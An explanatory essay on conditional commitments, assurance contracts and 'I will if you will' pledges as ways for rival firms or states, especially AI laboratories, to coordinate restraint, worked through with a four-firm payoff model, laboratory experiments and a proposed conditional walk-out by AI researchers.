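# Conditional Commitments and Assurance Mechanisms for Restraint Among Technology Rivals

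## Why rivals who prefer joint restraint still race

Companies and states sometimes adopt a technology that each would forgo if the others did too. Restraint here means not adopting a technology that one could adopt now, or slowing its development. A conditional commitment is a promise to do something specific if others do something specific. For example, a government might promise to stop testing a weapon if its rival stops, or a company to delay a product if its competitors delay theirs. Assurance mechanisms are the broader set of arrangements that give each party reason to expect restraint from the others, such as inspections, treaty clauses on joining and leaving, and pledges that bind nobody until enough parties have signed.

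The subject drew new attention in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that other heads of American AI firms soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to build the necessary tools. Fudenberg and Koh see the main obstacle in the reasoning of individual firms, any of which may expect its competitors to keep going while it holds back.

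### "If we don't, others will"

That reasoning is much older than AI, and people apply it to states as readily as to firms. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) describe a typical example in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every field. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, replied that the United States would hand China an enormous advantage if it stopped alone. It cited the announcement by Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, of a plan to reach superintelligence with more than 53 billion dollars of investment.

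The argument that a technology will be developed anyway can rest on two different claims. The first is that inventions, once under way, cannot be stopped. *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, an ethicist's article in Discover, calls this a deterministic view of technology and considers it misleading. *But it will happen anyway* (2009), a post on the Oxford philosophy blog Practical Ethics, treats it as an empirical claim that is plainly untrue without qualification, since nobody supposes that the experiments of Nazi doctors must recur merely because someone can conceive of them. The second claim is that a particular competitor has a reason to continue, which can be true even if the technology is not inevitable.

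The claim about incentives gives a sound reason for racing when the rivals will go ahead whatever this party does and this party's own conduct adds nothing to the harm. In a 1975 paper, summarised in Pomona College's course notes *Making No Difference* (2019), the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined a case that comes close to meeting both conditions. A scientist takes a job in a chemical weapons laboratory, reasoning that someone else would otherwise fill it. There is one vacancy, and the weapons get made either way.

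Most races lack one of the two conditions, because harm may accumulate in portions too small to notice or one party's conduct may alter what the others do. To illustrate the first case, Glover imagines a hundred bandits who each take one bean from each of a hundred plates. No villager can detect any single theft, yet every villager loses lunch and every bandit has stolen a lunch's worth of beans. Glover calls effects of the second kind spirals, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on artificial general intelligence, relies on one when it argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. An essay in TIME describes a version of the argument for racing with a further premise, that a more reckless laboratory will take the lead if a safer one pauses, but every rival can claim to be the safer one.

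### A game with four firms

A game with four firms shows how the argument for racing can be correct for each firm yet leave them all worse off. Each firm chooses to hold back or to race. A firm that holds back gives every firm, including itself, a benefit of 2 and bears a cost of 5. If all four race, each gets 0. If all four hold back, each gets 8 − 5 = 3. If only one firm races, it gets 6 from the other three and bears no cost. If only one holds back, it gets 2 − 5 = −3.

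| How many of the other three hold back | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from holding back | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Payoff from racing | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Payoff from racing if disaster also reaches a lone racer | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

In the first two rows of payoffs, racing beats holding back by 3 in every column, because a firm that restrains itself spends 5 and recovers only 2. The remaining 6 units of benefit go to its rivals. Racing is therefore each firm's best choice whatever the others do, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. All four race and get 0, although all four would prefer the 3 they would each get if they all held back. Better information would not help them, since no firm has misunderstood anything.

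This is a prisoner's dilemma. In the story behind the name, as the philosopher Pettit tells it, a district attorney who lacks evidence against two prisoners interviews them separately and offers each a deal that leads both to confess. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) define the many-player version, which they call a strict social dilemma, by three conditions. Each act of cooperation raises the group's total payoff, each player does better by defecting, and everyone prefers universal cooperation to universal defection. The four firms meet all three, since each firm's restraint adds 8 to the group's benefits and 5 to its costs. A firm that races while the others hold back is a free rider, because it benefits from their restraint.

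Now change one number. Suppose the technology carries a danger that would reach a lone racer too, so that it ends with 2 instead of 6. The table's bottom row holds the new payoffs. A firm that expects the other three to hold back now compares 3 with 2 and holds back as well. Joint restraint has become stable, in the sense that no firm gains by leaving it alone. Joint racing is stable too: a firm that expects even one rival to race still does better by racing. (A disaster that reached one racer would presumably reach two, and if it cut their payoff from 4 to below 1, a firm would hold back with only two others doing so.)

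Economists call this an assurance game, and philosophers often call it a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. The economist Amartya Sen's *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967), a paper on how much a society should save, contrasts this "assurance problem" with an "isolation paradox". As Hammond (2008) restates them in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, defection is always the best reply in the isolation paradox, whereas in the assurance problem cooperation is the best reply if, and only if, everyone else cooperates.

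### Confidence and binding ties

In the assurance game, the payoffs in the table determine how confident a firm must be in its rivals. Holding back gains a firm 1 if all three others do the same and loses it 3 otherwise, so it is the better choice when the firm puts the chance of full restraint above three-quarters. If the firm judges its rivals one at a time and treats their choices as independent, it must be about 91 percent sure of each. With nine rivals and the same gain and loss, the figure would be about 97 percent. Firms need less confidence when the disaster is worse. If a lone racer ended with −3, a one-third chance of full restraint would be enough. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization makes the general point in *Co-ordinated contributions* that players can cooperate on probabilities well short of certainty, but that the worst outcome remains possible even when each knows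 that the other would prefer to cooperate.

Talk can supply some of this confidence. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes a two-player stag hunt in which a player who announces "Stag" and is believed has every reason to hunt the stag. A player who hunts hare gets 0 whatever the partner does, and so gains nothing by lying. Among the four firms, however, a firm that has decided to race because it doubts one rival still earns 4 if the other two hold back and only 2 if just one does, so it gains if they believe a false promise of restraint. Rivals therefore have grounds to ask for evidence as well as announcements.

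Confidence in rivals' restraint does not solve the prisoner's dilemma. A firm that is certain its rivals will hold back still prefers the payoff of 6 from racing to the 3 from restraint, and the more it trusts them, the safer free riding looks. In this game, the firms need a way to make each one's restraint depend on the others'. Dafoe and colleagues show that a single binding promise is enough in the two-player version, because if one player can commit to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other strictly prefers to cooperate.

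With four firms, one such promise is not enough. If one firm binds itself to hold back only if the other three do, a firm that defects loses that rival's restraint but still gets 4 from the remaining two, more than the 3 it would get from joint restraint. If two firms jointly bind themselves to hold back only if both of the others do, a defector gets just 2, and the two unbound firms face an assurance game between themselves. If three firms bind themselves in this way, the last firm gets 3 if it holds back and 0 if it defects.

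### When joint restraint is not what a party wants

A conditional promise offers a party everyone's restraint in exchange for its own, so it fails if the party would refuse that exchange. In the prisoner's dilemma, each firm would most like to race while the others hold back, but it prefers joint restraint to a race among all of them. Some parties have the opposite preference and would rather everyone race than everyone hold back. If holding back lowered the payoff of one of the four firms by 9 instead of 5, for example, that firm would end with −1 under joint restraint and would prefer the race.

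Game theorists call a game with this ranking Deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a race whose payoffs in each round have this ranking: 2.4 for an unsafe player facing a safe one, 2 each if both are unsafe, 1 each if both are safe, and 0.6 for a lone safe player. The race becomes a dilemma only because unsafe play also builds up a risk to the player. Once that risk can exceed about 13 percent, two safe players do better over the whole race than two unsafe ones. A payment, a penalty or new evidence of danger could shift a party's ranking in the same way.

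A conditional promise can also fail because the rival does not believe the condition. In one possible outcome of Roussel and colleagues' model of two rival states, the leader fears catastrophe enough to pause even while the laggard races, and the laggard keeps racing because it sees a small chance to overtake. The leader could announce that it will pause only if the laggard does, but the laggard knows that the leader would pause anyway.

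A party that cares about relative gains values its lead over rivals as well as its own result, and this can turn a game that favours restraint into one that does not. Suppose each firm in the assurance game subtracts from its own payoff some fraction of its rivals' average payoff. Joint restraint gives every firm 3, while a firm that races alone gets 2 and leaves the others with 1 each. If the fraction is one-half, the firm values both outcomes at 1.5. If it is any larger, the firm prefers to race alone, and the game is again a prisoner's dilemma, though the technology and its dangers have not changed. If the fraction reaches one, joint restraint is worth 0, the same as joint racing, and no agreement can make all the firms better off.

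Disputes over AI therefore depend heavily on how much rivals value a lead. Fudenberg and Koh take a middle position, assuming that a firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, but that equal progress makes both firms richer. A joint pause then reduces both firms' profits in exchange for a lower risk of disaster. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* takes an extreme view, arguing that the United States and China both know the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first because the winner takes everything. *Against racing to AGI* disputes that last premise, on which the conclusion depends, and argues that the upside of winning may be overestimated. Roussel and colleagues vary the size of the winner's advantage and find that the smaller it is, the less danger is needed to make a joint pause stable.

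### Four kinds of commitment

Dafoe and colleagues sort commitments by whether a party can make them alone and whether they depend on what others do or on some event. The table applies their scheme to the four firms.

| | Unconditional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral (one party binds itself) | "We will hold back." | "We will hold back if the other three do." |
| Multilateral (several parties must consent) | "All four of us will hold back." | "All four of us will hold back unless an outsider passes a stated level." |

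A unilateral, unconditional commitment is the easiest kind to make, since a party only has to take a step it cannot easily reverse. Such a step can persuade others who are waiting for reassurance, as when a large firm commits to a technical standard and others follow. In the assurance game, one firm's irrevocable restraint leaves each of the others with two rivals to worry about instead of three, and the confidence they need in each rival's restraint falls from about 91 to 87 percent. In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm that makes the same commitment gives up 6 units of benefit without changing anyone's best choice.

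Unilateral conditional commitments are more powerful than multilateral ones but harder to build, because a party must bind itself to a pattern of behaviour and convince others that the pattern will hold. Most conditional commitments in practice may therefore be multilateral, and contracts are the standard case. The two kinds can be hard to tell apart, however. Dafoe and colleagues cite the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, in which each participating American state agrees to award its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states do the same. Each state acts by itself, but once enough have acted, the result is equivalent to a joint agreement.

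### What any mechanism must settle

Whatever its legal form, an arrangement for joint restraint has to answer six questions, and the four firms show why each matters.

- Who must join? In the prisoner's dilemma, three firms that hold back earn 1 each even while the fourth races, whereas two would earn −1 each. A pact of three is worth having, but it pays the firm outside it 6.
- What triggers it? A pledge can bind at once, or only when the number of parties reaches a threshold; an assurance contract is a pledge of the second sort. If the four firms set the threshold at four, each of them is pivotal, meaning that its refusal alone keeps the pact from binding.
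- What does it limit? Parties can restrict research, testing, production or sale. A limit on one of these leaves room to race through another.
- How do the parties check it? Verification decides how long a cheat can go unnoticed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a longer lag before a firm's internal progress becomes visible lets it build a larger lead before its rival can respond, which makes pacing harder to sustain.
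- What follows a breach? A signatory that races while the other three hold back gains 3 over staying in, so a certain fine of more than 3 would remove the temptation. If the only sanction is that the others resume racing, the firms that kept their word lose by it too.
- When does it end? A fixed last day can undo a pact that rests on the threat of retaliation. Willis and colleagues set out the logic for repeated games: players expect defection in the final round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the reasoning runs back to the present.

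## Assurance contracts

In an assurance contract, an organiser sets out what each signer must do, how many signatures the contract needs and when the offer closes. If enough parties sign by the deadline, every signer must do as promised; otherwise, the contract releases everyone. Crowdfunding sites work the same way, collecting pledges only when a project reaches its target. If the four firms in the previous section used such a contract, signers would promise to hold back, but would go on racing if too few firms signed.

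Economists first took up assurance contracts as a way to pay for public goods, which benefit people whether or not they contributed. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, names Brubaker (1975) as an early proponent and uses a flood to show how the contracts work. A town can stay dry only if its dike reaches six feet. A resident who works on the dike alone loses 100 in wasted effort. If the others build it, a resident who helps ends with 900 and one who stays home ends with 950. Residents may therefore stay home because they fear wasting their effort or because they want to let others do the work. If the mayor promises to start only when enough workers turn up, no one risks losing 100, but a resident still ends up 50 better off by staying home if the others build the dike. If he promises to start only when everyone turns up, staying home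 earns nothing, because the dike won't be built if anyone is missing.

### Four signatures or three

The mayor's two promises correspond to two thresholds for the four firms. The table gives one firm's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma version of their game, assuming that every firm not bound by the contract will race.

| How many of the other three sign | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four must sign: payoff from signing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
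| All four must sign: payoff from refusing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three are enough: payoff from signing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Three are enough: payoff from refusing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

When all four firms must sign, signing is weakly dominant for any firm that prefers the pact to a race, meaning that it is never worse than refusing and is better if the other three sign. No firm can free-ride, because the pact fails unless everyone signs, but this also lets any one firm block it. A firm that would rather see everyone race, such as one for which holding back costs 9 instead of 5, will refuse. The other three then get 0, although a pact without it would have given them 1 each.

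If three signatures are enough, one reluctant firm cannot stop the rest, but every firm would now prefer to be the one outside. When exactly three sign, no signer gains by withdrawing, since the pact would collapse and its payoff would fall from 1 to 0. The outsider doesn't gain by signing either, since its payoff would fall from 6 to 3. The contract doesn't determine which firm stays out. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984) analysed contracts in which each person gives a fixed sum or nothing, and concentrated on the case where everyone signs with the same probability. For the four firms that probability is one-half, so the pact gets at least three signatures only 5 times in 16, or about 31 percent.

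Each step below unanimity therefore lets one more party refuse without blocking the agreement, but it also gives parties a reason to refuse. Whether vetoes or free riding are the greater danger depends on the payoffs. If the technology's risks would also reach a lone racer and reduce its payoff to 2, as in the assurance game, the fourth firm does better by joining three signers than by staying out. A threshold of three then removes the veto without encouraging free riding.

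Tabarrok works out the best threshold for a profit-seeking organiser who knows how the parties' valuations of the agreement are distributed, but not how much each party values it. The best threshold is at or just above the number of people likely to accept, where each signature has the best chance of being decisive. If valuations are spread evenly from zero to some maximum, the best threshold is about half the group, and the contract succeeds about half the time. If valuations cluster closely around an average, the organiser can require nearly everyone to sign, and in Tabarrok's example the best threshold for a group of 100 is all 100.

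### When nobody signs

Even a contract that nobody has reason to refuse may attract no signatures. If a firm expects at least one other to refuse, it earns 0 whether it signs or not, so it is an equilibrium for all four firms to refuse. Every other outcome with two or more refusals is also an equilibrium, for a total of 11 of the 16 possible outcomes. Tabarrok puts the number of equilibria for a group of 25 at more than 33 million, and the contract fails in all but one of them.

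Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, argue that sensible people would not end up in most of these outcomes. Suppose two neighbours want a streetlight that costs 1, and each values it at 0.6. Each may pledge any amount, which is refunded if the total falls short of 1. If each pledges 0.5, the light goes up and each gains 0.1. If both pledge nothing, neither can gain by changing their pledge alone, because they would have to pay 1 for a light they value at 0.6. But neither should pledge more than 0.6, because pledging 0.6 always does at least as well. Each can then work out that the light needs at least 0.4 from them. Because of the refund, a pledge between 0.4 and 0.6 risks nothing, so neither has a good reason to pledge nothing.

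Bagnoli and Lipman prove the result for any number of people. They exclude strategies of this kind, along with equilibria that a small chance of mistakes would upset. The remaining outcomes are exactly the core, the set of outcomes that no subgroup could improve on with its own resources. The group builds the light whenever it is worth more to them than it costs.

The proof assumes that everyone knows how much everyone else values the light, which Bagnoli and Lipman call a very strong assumption. It also assumes that pledging has no downside. Tabarrok points out that even a small inconvenience, such as the walk to the town hall, gives people who expect failure a definite reason to stay home, and that their staying home then causes the failure. A company is likely to face a larger downside, since signing shows investors and rivals that it is willing to slow down. Figures from Kickstarter,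 the crowdfunding site, are consistent with this kind of collapse, though many of the failed projects presumably deserved to fail. By October 2018, 264,908 projects had missed their targets, and about 84 percent of those had raised a fifth or less of the sum they needed.

Restraint often comes in degrees, which a single count of pledges handles badly. Bagnoli and Lipman suppose that one streetlight costs 1 and two cost 2.3, and that each of two neighbours values the first at 1 and the second at 0.7. Two lights are best for the pair, but the neighbour who pledges more can cut his pledge by 1, keep the first light and lose only the 0.7 that the second was worth to him. They propose collecting for one light at a time and stopping when a round falls short. Rivals could copy this with a series of short pauses, each needing fresh signatures, so a party that cut its contribution would end the series.

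### A bonus for signers if the contract fails

Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract is designed to prevent the "nobody signs" outcome by having the organiser pay a bonus to each signer if too few people sign. Suppose all four firms must sign and each signer gets 1 if the contract fails. Signing now earns 1 if any other firm refuses and 3 if none does, while refusing earns 0 either way. Each firm should therefore sign whatever it expects the others to do, so a general refusal is no longer an equilibrium. Any bonus larger than the cost of signing has this effect, and the organiser never pays it if all four sign. Tabarrok compares the promise to a guarantee of bank deposits, which prevents the bank run that would trigger it. In his example in Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), a donor who expects the others to give pays 80 dollars for a public good worth 100 to him, and one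 who expects them not to give pledges and collects the bonus.

A bonus does less when the pact needs only three of the four firms to sign, because a firm that refuses still earns 6 if the other three sign. If every firm signs with the same probability, a bonus of 1 raises that probability from 50 to 63 percent and the chance of a pact from 31 to 53 percent.

In Tabarrok's model, an entrepreneur funds the bonus and charges the signers a fee if the contract succeeds. His profit is highest when he requires every signature and charges each person slightly less than the good is worth to them. Each of the four firms gains 3 from joint restraint, so he could collect almost 12. Competition among entrepreneurs would push the fee down. However, rival companies seem unlikely to pay a private entrepreneur for a pact, so a government or a foundation would probably have to fund the bonus. *Threshold Implementation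 with Refund Bonuses in Decentralized Financial Markets*, a study of crowdfunding, adds that offering a bonus signals a good project, since the organiser pays it only if fundraising fails.

The funder's main risk is misjudging the firms' preferences. If one firm prefers the race, it will refuse, and the funder must pay the three signers, who then resume racing. If the bonus exceeded 4, the firms could also profit by arranging for one of them to refuse, because the three signers would together collect more than the 12 that all four firms gain from joint restraint.

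Large groups also make the contract harder to finance from fees. In Tabarrok's example with evenly spread valuations, the organiser's profit depends on the chance that the count lands exactly on the threshold, which shrinks as the group grows. If the good costs nothing to produce, profit under his formula rises only with the square root of the group's size, so 100 times as many people yield ten times the profit. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that such contracts are unlikely to raise much money unless the organiser can identify many people who value the good above some floor. Identifying them is easier with four firms, which an organiser can study one by one, than with thousands of employees.

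### What happens in the laboratory

Experimenters have tested refunds for decades, mostly with students and small sums. Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker (1989) gave groups a fund that paid out only if contributions reached a set level, and tested three levels. Higher levels raised contributions, but groups missed them more often, and the increase faded over the game. Offering refunds if the group fell short also raised contributions.

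*Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions* (Cadsby and Maynes, 1999) separated these effects in 45 sessions. In each of 14 or 25 rounds, ten students received ten tokens each and privately chose how many to give. If the group's total reached 25, 50 or 75 tokens, depending on the session, everyone received a reward. With a threshold of 50 and a low reward, contributions in two sessions without refunds fell to almost nothing, and neither group ever reached the threshold. In the matching session with refunds, contributions averaged 47 tokens through the end, and the group succeeded in 7 of 25 rounds.

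Refunds kept people pledging, but groups did not always reach the threshold. With a threshold of 75 and a reward of 10, the two groups with refunds averaged 72 and 67 tokens but succeeded only two and three times in 25 rounds, about as often as the group without refunds, which averaged 15 tokens and succeeded twice. Refunds helped more clearly when rewards were higher. Students who had to give all their tokens or none contributed less than students who could choose an amount, which is evidence against yes-or-no pledges. Larger groups do not necessarily do worse. In a one-shot experiment by Rondeau, Schulze and Poe with refunds and large groups of students, total contributions roughly matched the good's value to the group.

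Cason and Zubrickas later tested the bonus in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (2017), making it proportional to each person's pledge. Their theory predicts that fundraising succeeds as long as the bonuses on offer do not exceed the net value of the good. Subjects responded to the incentive as predicted, but with the kind of systematic errors that arise when people are more likely, but not certain, to choose better options. In *Donation based crowdfunding with refund bonuses* (2019), Cason and Zubrickas found that bonuses substantially raised the success rate when people could choose among several projects, and that the gains outweighed the bonuses paid.

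*Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) uses the experimental design closest to real fundraising. Groups of ten had two minutes to pledge 300 experimental dollars to a project worth between 20 and 100 to each of them. Each person knew only their own value, and everyone could watch the total rise. Without a refund bonus, campaigns that started slowly usually failed by a wide margin. A bonus of 20 percent on pledges made in the first minute raised the success rate by more than half, and people kept contributing after the offer ended.

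Paying the bonus on all pledges also raised the success rate, but it caused a last-minute rush in which some groups misjudged the total and fell short. A 10 percent bonus worked less well than a 20 percent bonus. In theory the timing should not matter, since a refundable pledge costs nothing until the end. Cason and colleagues conclude that people read early pledges as a sign of whether others intend to cooperate.

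The most recent test, also by Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, bears directly on the firm that would rather stay outside. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes an experiment in which owners decide whether to sell to a buyer who needs several of the assets, and an owner who holds out while enough others sell can earn more. By the second half of the sessions, a bonus for willing sellers had raised total sales by 35 percent, and groups reached the threshold nearly twice as often. The improvement is large but, like the four-firm calculation, falls short of a solution. Tabarrok writes in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that the bonuses have been proven in the laboratory. Zubrickas, who developed the proportional bonus, took part in all four of these studies and Tabarrok in two, so replication by others would be valuable.

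### From paying to holding back

Assurance contracts suit the money pledges in these experiments because a crowdfunding site can collect every pledge at the deadline, and donors then have nothing left to do. A firm that signs a pact of restraint hands over nothing at the deadline. It promises not to do something for months or years, and it can break that promise at any time. Tabarrok assumes that someone can enforce the contract, and he addresses doubts about whether the organiser will pay the bonus. In a pact of restraint, the signers' conduct is harder to enforce than that payment.

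The firms could back their promises of restraint with deposits that they forfeit if they race. Like a fine, the deposit would have to exceed the 3 that a firm gains by cheating, or 6 if inspectors caught a cheat only half the time. Either way, someone must observe the breach and rule on it, and research inside a company's buildings is much harder to see than a missing payment.

Refunds are also less effective here. A donor gets everything back if a campaign fails, but a firm whose pact collapses after six months cannot recover that time. The contract therefore protects the firm against too few signatures but not against a later breach. The race also continues while the organiser gathers signatures, so the bonus for early signers is attractive because it shortens the wait.

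The main difference between the dike and the pact is that a firm outside the pact can build what the others agreed not to build, whereas a neighbour who refused to help cannot lower a finished dike. If one racing firm cancelled the whole benefit of the others' restraint, three signers would end with −5 each instead of 1. Only a unanimous pact would then be worth having, so every firm would again have a veto. Even a unanimous pact covers only the firms that exist when the contract opens, so a fifth company that acquires the technology a year later owes the signers nothing. A pact of restraint therefore needs a term, unnecessary in a fundraising campaign, that releases the signers if an outsider passes a stated level.

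### A conditional walk-out by AI researchers

A 2026 proposal, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, applies the idea to employees instead of companies. Each signer would agree to stop advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at each leading laboratory also signed. The author leaves N and K open and provisionally lists the laboratories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Signers could take leave, walk out against company policy, or keep working but only on safety projects. The author took inspiration from synthetic biologists who voluntarily halted work on mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules).

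A website would verify each signer's name and employer, keep the names secret unless the pledge took effect, and publish a running count for each laboratory without naming the laboratory. Signers could withdraw, and would be expected to if they left the laboratory. Before building the site, the author wants to survey laboratory employees on whether they would publicly sign any version of the pledge and, if not, why not. The survey would probably need approval from an ethics board, and therefore a university or similar partner, because it would collect sensitive views from people whose employers might identify them. The author knows of no risk-free way to confirm a work email address.

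The pledge combines the two thresholds from the four-firm example, requiring every laboratory but only some employees at each, so every laboratory has a veto. If each of the seven had an independent 80 percent chance of producing N signatures, all seven would do so only 21 percent of the time. Leaving out Alibaba and DeepSeek would raise the figure to 33 percent, but both would be free to continue, and the author does not know whether Western researchers would still sign. Once a laboratory has its N signatures, its other researchers can keep working without endangering the pledge. Using the same N for every laboratory would also require signatures from a much larger share of a small research staff than of a large one.

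The author expects mostly personal barriers. Signers could lose their income, jobs and standing in the field. The author cites an estimate that about two-thirds of the top AI talent in the United States was educated abroad. Researchers on H-1B work visas who lost their jobs would have 60 days to find another sponsor. Researchers in China might also face government scrutiny.

Nearly all of these losses would come after the pledge took effect, so a bonus paid if it failed to take effect would not cover them. Such a bonus would also require the organiser to pay people whose names are supposed to stay secret. Money for lost salaries and help with visas would address the losses more directly, and the author asks readers what kinds of support would make signing realistic.

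The author hopes the public count would warn signers when the pledge was about to take effect and, even if it never did, show that they were willing to make real sacrifices. But in experiments by Cason and colleagues, campaigns that started slowly rarely recovered, and a count stuck at a handful might discourage others from signing. The author thinks even a stalled count would be of some use, because it would weaken the case for letting the industry regulate itself.

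One commenter questioned whether a walk-out would slow progress at all, since advances may depend more on a laboratory's resources than on its researchers. The commenter also wanted signers to commit explicitly to safety work, above all to keeping models' reasoning open to inspection. The comment compared laboratories on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. The leading model then scored 160, Meta's best 155 and xAI's best 154, and the leaders were gaining 13.6 points a year. The commenter concluded that the laboratories they distrusted were two to five months behind, and that a year-long pause would therefore need the help of xAI's staff.

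The author replied that laboratories are generally thought to still need their researchers, though there may be little time left in which a walk-out could matter, and that Meta and xAI were already on the list. The estimated gap also limits how long a partial walk-out could last, because a laboratory outside the pledge that trails by four months could take the lead during a six-month stoppage.

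## How "I will if you will" pledges work

Rivals with no organiser to run an assurance contract can still each publish a pledge stating how much they will hold back, depending on what the others do. A company might promise to delay by one month for every month a competitor delays, or by six months if any competitor delays by three.

An "I will if you will" pledge influences a rival only if the rival expects the pledger to keep it. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, credit Thomas Schelling with observing in 1956 that a player can do better by committing himself in advance. He might, for example, delegate his decision to an agent under instructions he cannot reverse. Without such a device, a promise to answer restraint with restraint is hard to believe, because once the rival has held back, the pledger already has what it wanted. Dafoe and colleagues list delegation,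 reputation, contracts and hardware as devices that can bind a party.

### Matching offers

Shops often make conditional promises, such as a promise to match any competitor's price. Suppose two shops sell a product for 500 dollars and one of them has made this promise. If the other cuts its price to 450, the first shop's price falls too, so the other wins no customers from it and earns 50 dollars less on each sale. Kalai and colleagues cite work from 1986 showing that when all sellers make this promise, each does best to charge what a monopolist would. Customers pay more as a result, but rivals in a technology race could use the same automatic response to encourage restraint.

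Matching can also reward a rival for holding back. If the payoffs in the four-firm prisoner's dilemma apply to each month of restraint, a firm that volunteers a month alone loses 3. If each of the other three has promised to add half a month for every month it volunteers, its offer produces two and a half months of restraint. Each month is worth 2 to the firm, so the total benefit of 5 exactly offsets the 5 it gives up by holding back. The volunteer gains at any higher rate of matching, and if the others match in full, it gains 3, as it would under a unanimous pact.

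A firm that refuses to match while the other two match in full has the same advantage as the outsider in the three-signature contract. The other two can remove that advantage only by making their offers depend on the refuser's offer. The promises then refer to one another, and someone has to work out what they jointly commit each firm to do.

### Letting the lowest pledge set the level

The simplest method is to hold everyone to the lowest pledge. Cramton, MacKay and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Global Carbon Pricing*, having first proposed it for climate agreements in *Nature* in 2015. They illustrate it with ten selfish players who have 10 dollars each. A referee doubles whatever the players put into a common pot and divides it equally, so a player who contributes a dollar gets 20 cents back. If the referee holds each player to their own pledge, each does best by pledging nothing,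 whatever the others do. In a second version, the referee collects only the lowest pledged amount from each player. Each extra dollar in that amount then costs every player a dollar and returns two. Nobody can lose by pledging all 10, and if everyone does, each ends with 20.

In this game, a single low pledge limits everyone's contribution. If one player pledges 2 dollars, all ten finish with 12. The players are also identical, whereas a country that expects to lose from an agreement would pledge nothing and so reduce everyone else's contribution to nothing. Cramton and colleagues therefore propose that countries vote on a common carbon price, with a supermajority rule that would produce a coalition of the willing. Each member would charge at least that price on average, through taxes or tradable permits, and keep the revenue. Rich members would pay into a fund for poor ones in proportion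 to the price, which would give poor countries a reason to vote for a higher price.

The proposal also depends on a common unit. Negotiators of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol suggested at least ten formulas for sharing out emission cuts and agreed on none, which is one reason Cramton and colleagues prefer a price. Restraint in technology has no obvious common unit, since a three-month delay hurts a firm about to release a product far more than a firm that is a year behind. The referee in the example also enforces every pledge, and Cramton and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal needs enforcement as well as a common commitment.

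### Promises that refer to each other

Suppose firm A promises to pause only if firm B does, and B promises to pause only if A does. Both keep their word if both pause or if neither does, so the promises don't determine which will happen. Other combinations of promises cannot all be kept. Kalai and colleagues describe two shops that each promise to undercut the other's price by 50 dollars, which no pair of prices can satisfy.

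When several outcomes would satisfy every pledge, a rule can select the one with the most restraint. Suppose firm A will delay its product by 6 months if any other firm delays by at least 3. Firm B will delay by 3 months if any other firm delays by at least 3. Firm C will delay by 3 months only if both of the others delay by at least 6. The procedure starts with the longest delay each firm has offered, changes the delay to zero for any firm whose condition isn't met, and repeats the check until nothing changes.

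| Step | A | B | C | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start from the full offers | 6 | 3 | 3 | The conditions of A and B hold. C's fails, because B delays by only 3. |
| Set C to zero | 6 | 3 | 0 | A's condition holds because of B, and B's because of A. Stop. |

The procedure works because more delay by the others can never reduce what any of these firms owes. No firm delays longer than its full offer in any outcome that keeps every promise, so a condition that fails when all firms delay by their full offers must also fail in all those outcomes. Working upwards from zero instead gives the other outcome that keeps every promise, in which nobody delays, because no firm owes anything until a rival has delayed by 3 months. If a firm promised to do the opposite of a rival, more delay by the rival could reduce what that firm owes, and the steps could then cycle forever.

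The firms might want to revise their terms after seeing the result. A delays by 6 months, but B would still have delayed by 3 if A had offered only 3, so A gains nothing from its extra three months. If B asked for 6 months in return for its 3, A would have a reason to keep its longer offer. B can also see from C's terms that C would join if B doubled its own delay, making the delays 6 months for A, 6 for B and 3 for C.

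Each firm can apply the procedure to the published pledges and reach the same answer without an organiser, provided all have agreed beforehand to be bound by the highest consistent outcome. Without that agreement, a firm that prefers to race can point to the outcome in which nobody delays and truthfully say it has broken no promise.

### Answering the promise instead of the act

Kalai and colleagues avoid circularity by making each promise depend on what the others have promised, which is already fixed, instead of on what they end up doing. In one of their examples, two divorcing spouses face a prisoner's dilemma, and each may hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, the lawyers cooperate, and a spouse who switches to a tough one only makes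 the other side aggressive too. Neither lawyer has to wait for the other to move, because each already knows whom the other spouse has hired.

The four firms could do the same by each publishing a binding pledge to hold back if the other three publish the identical pledge. The payoffs are the same as under the assurance contract that needs all four signatures, but no one has to run the arrangement.

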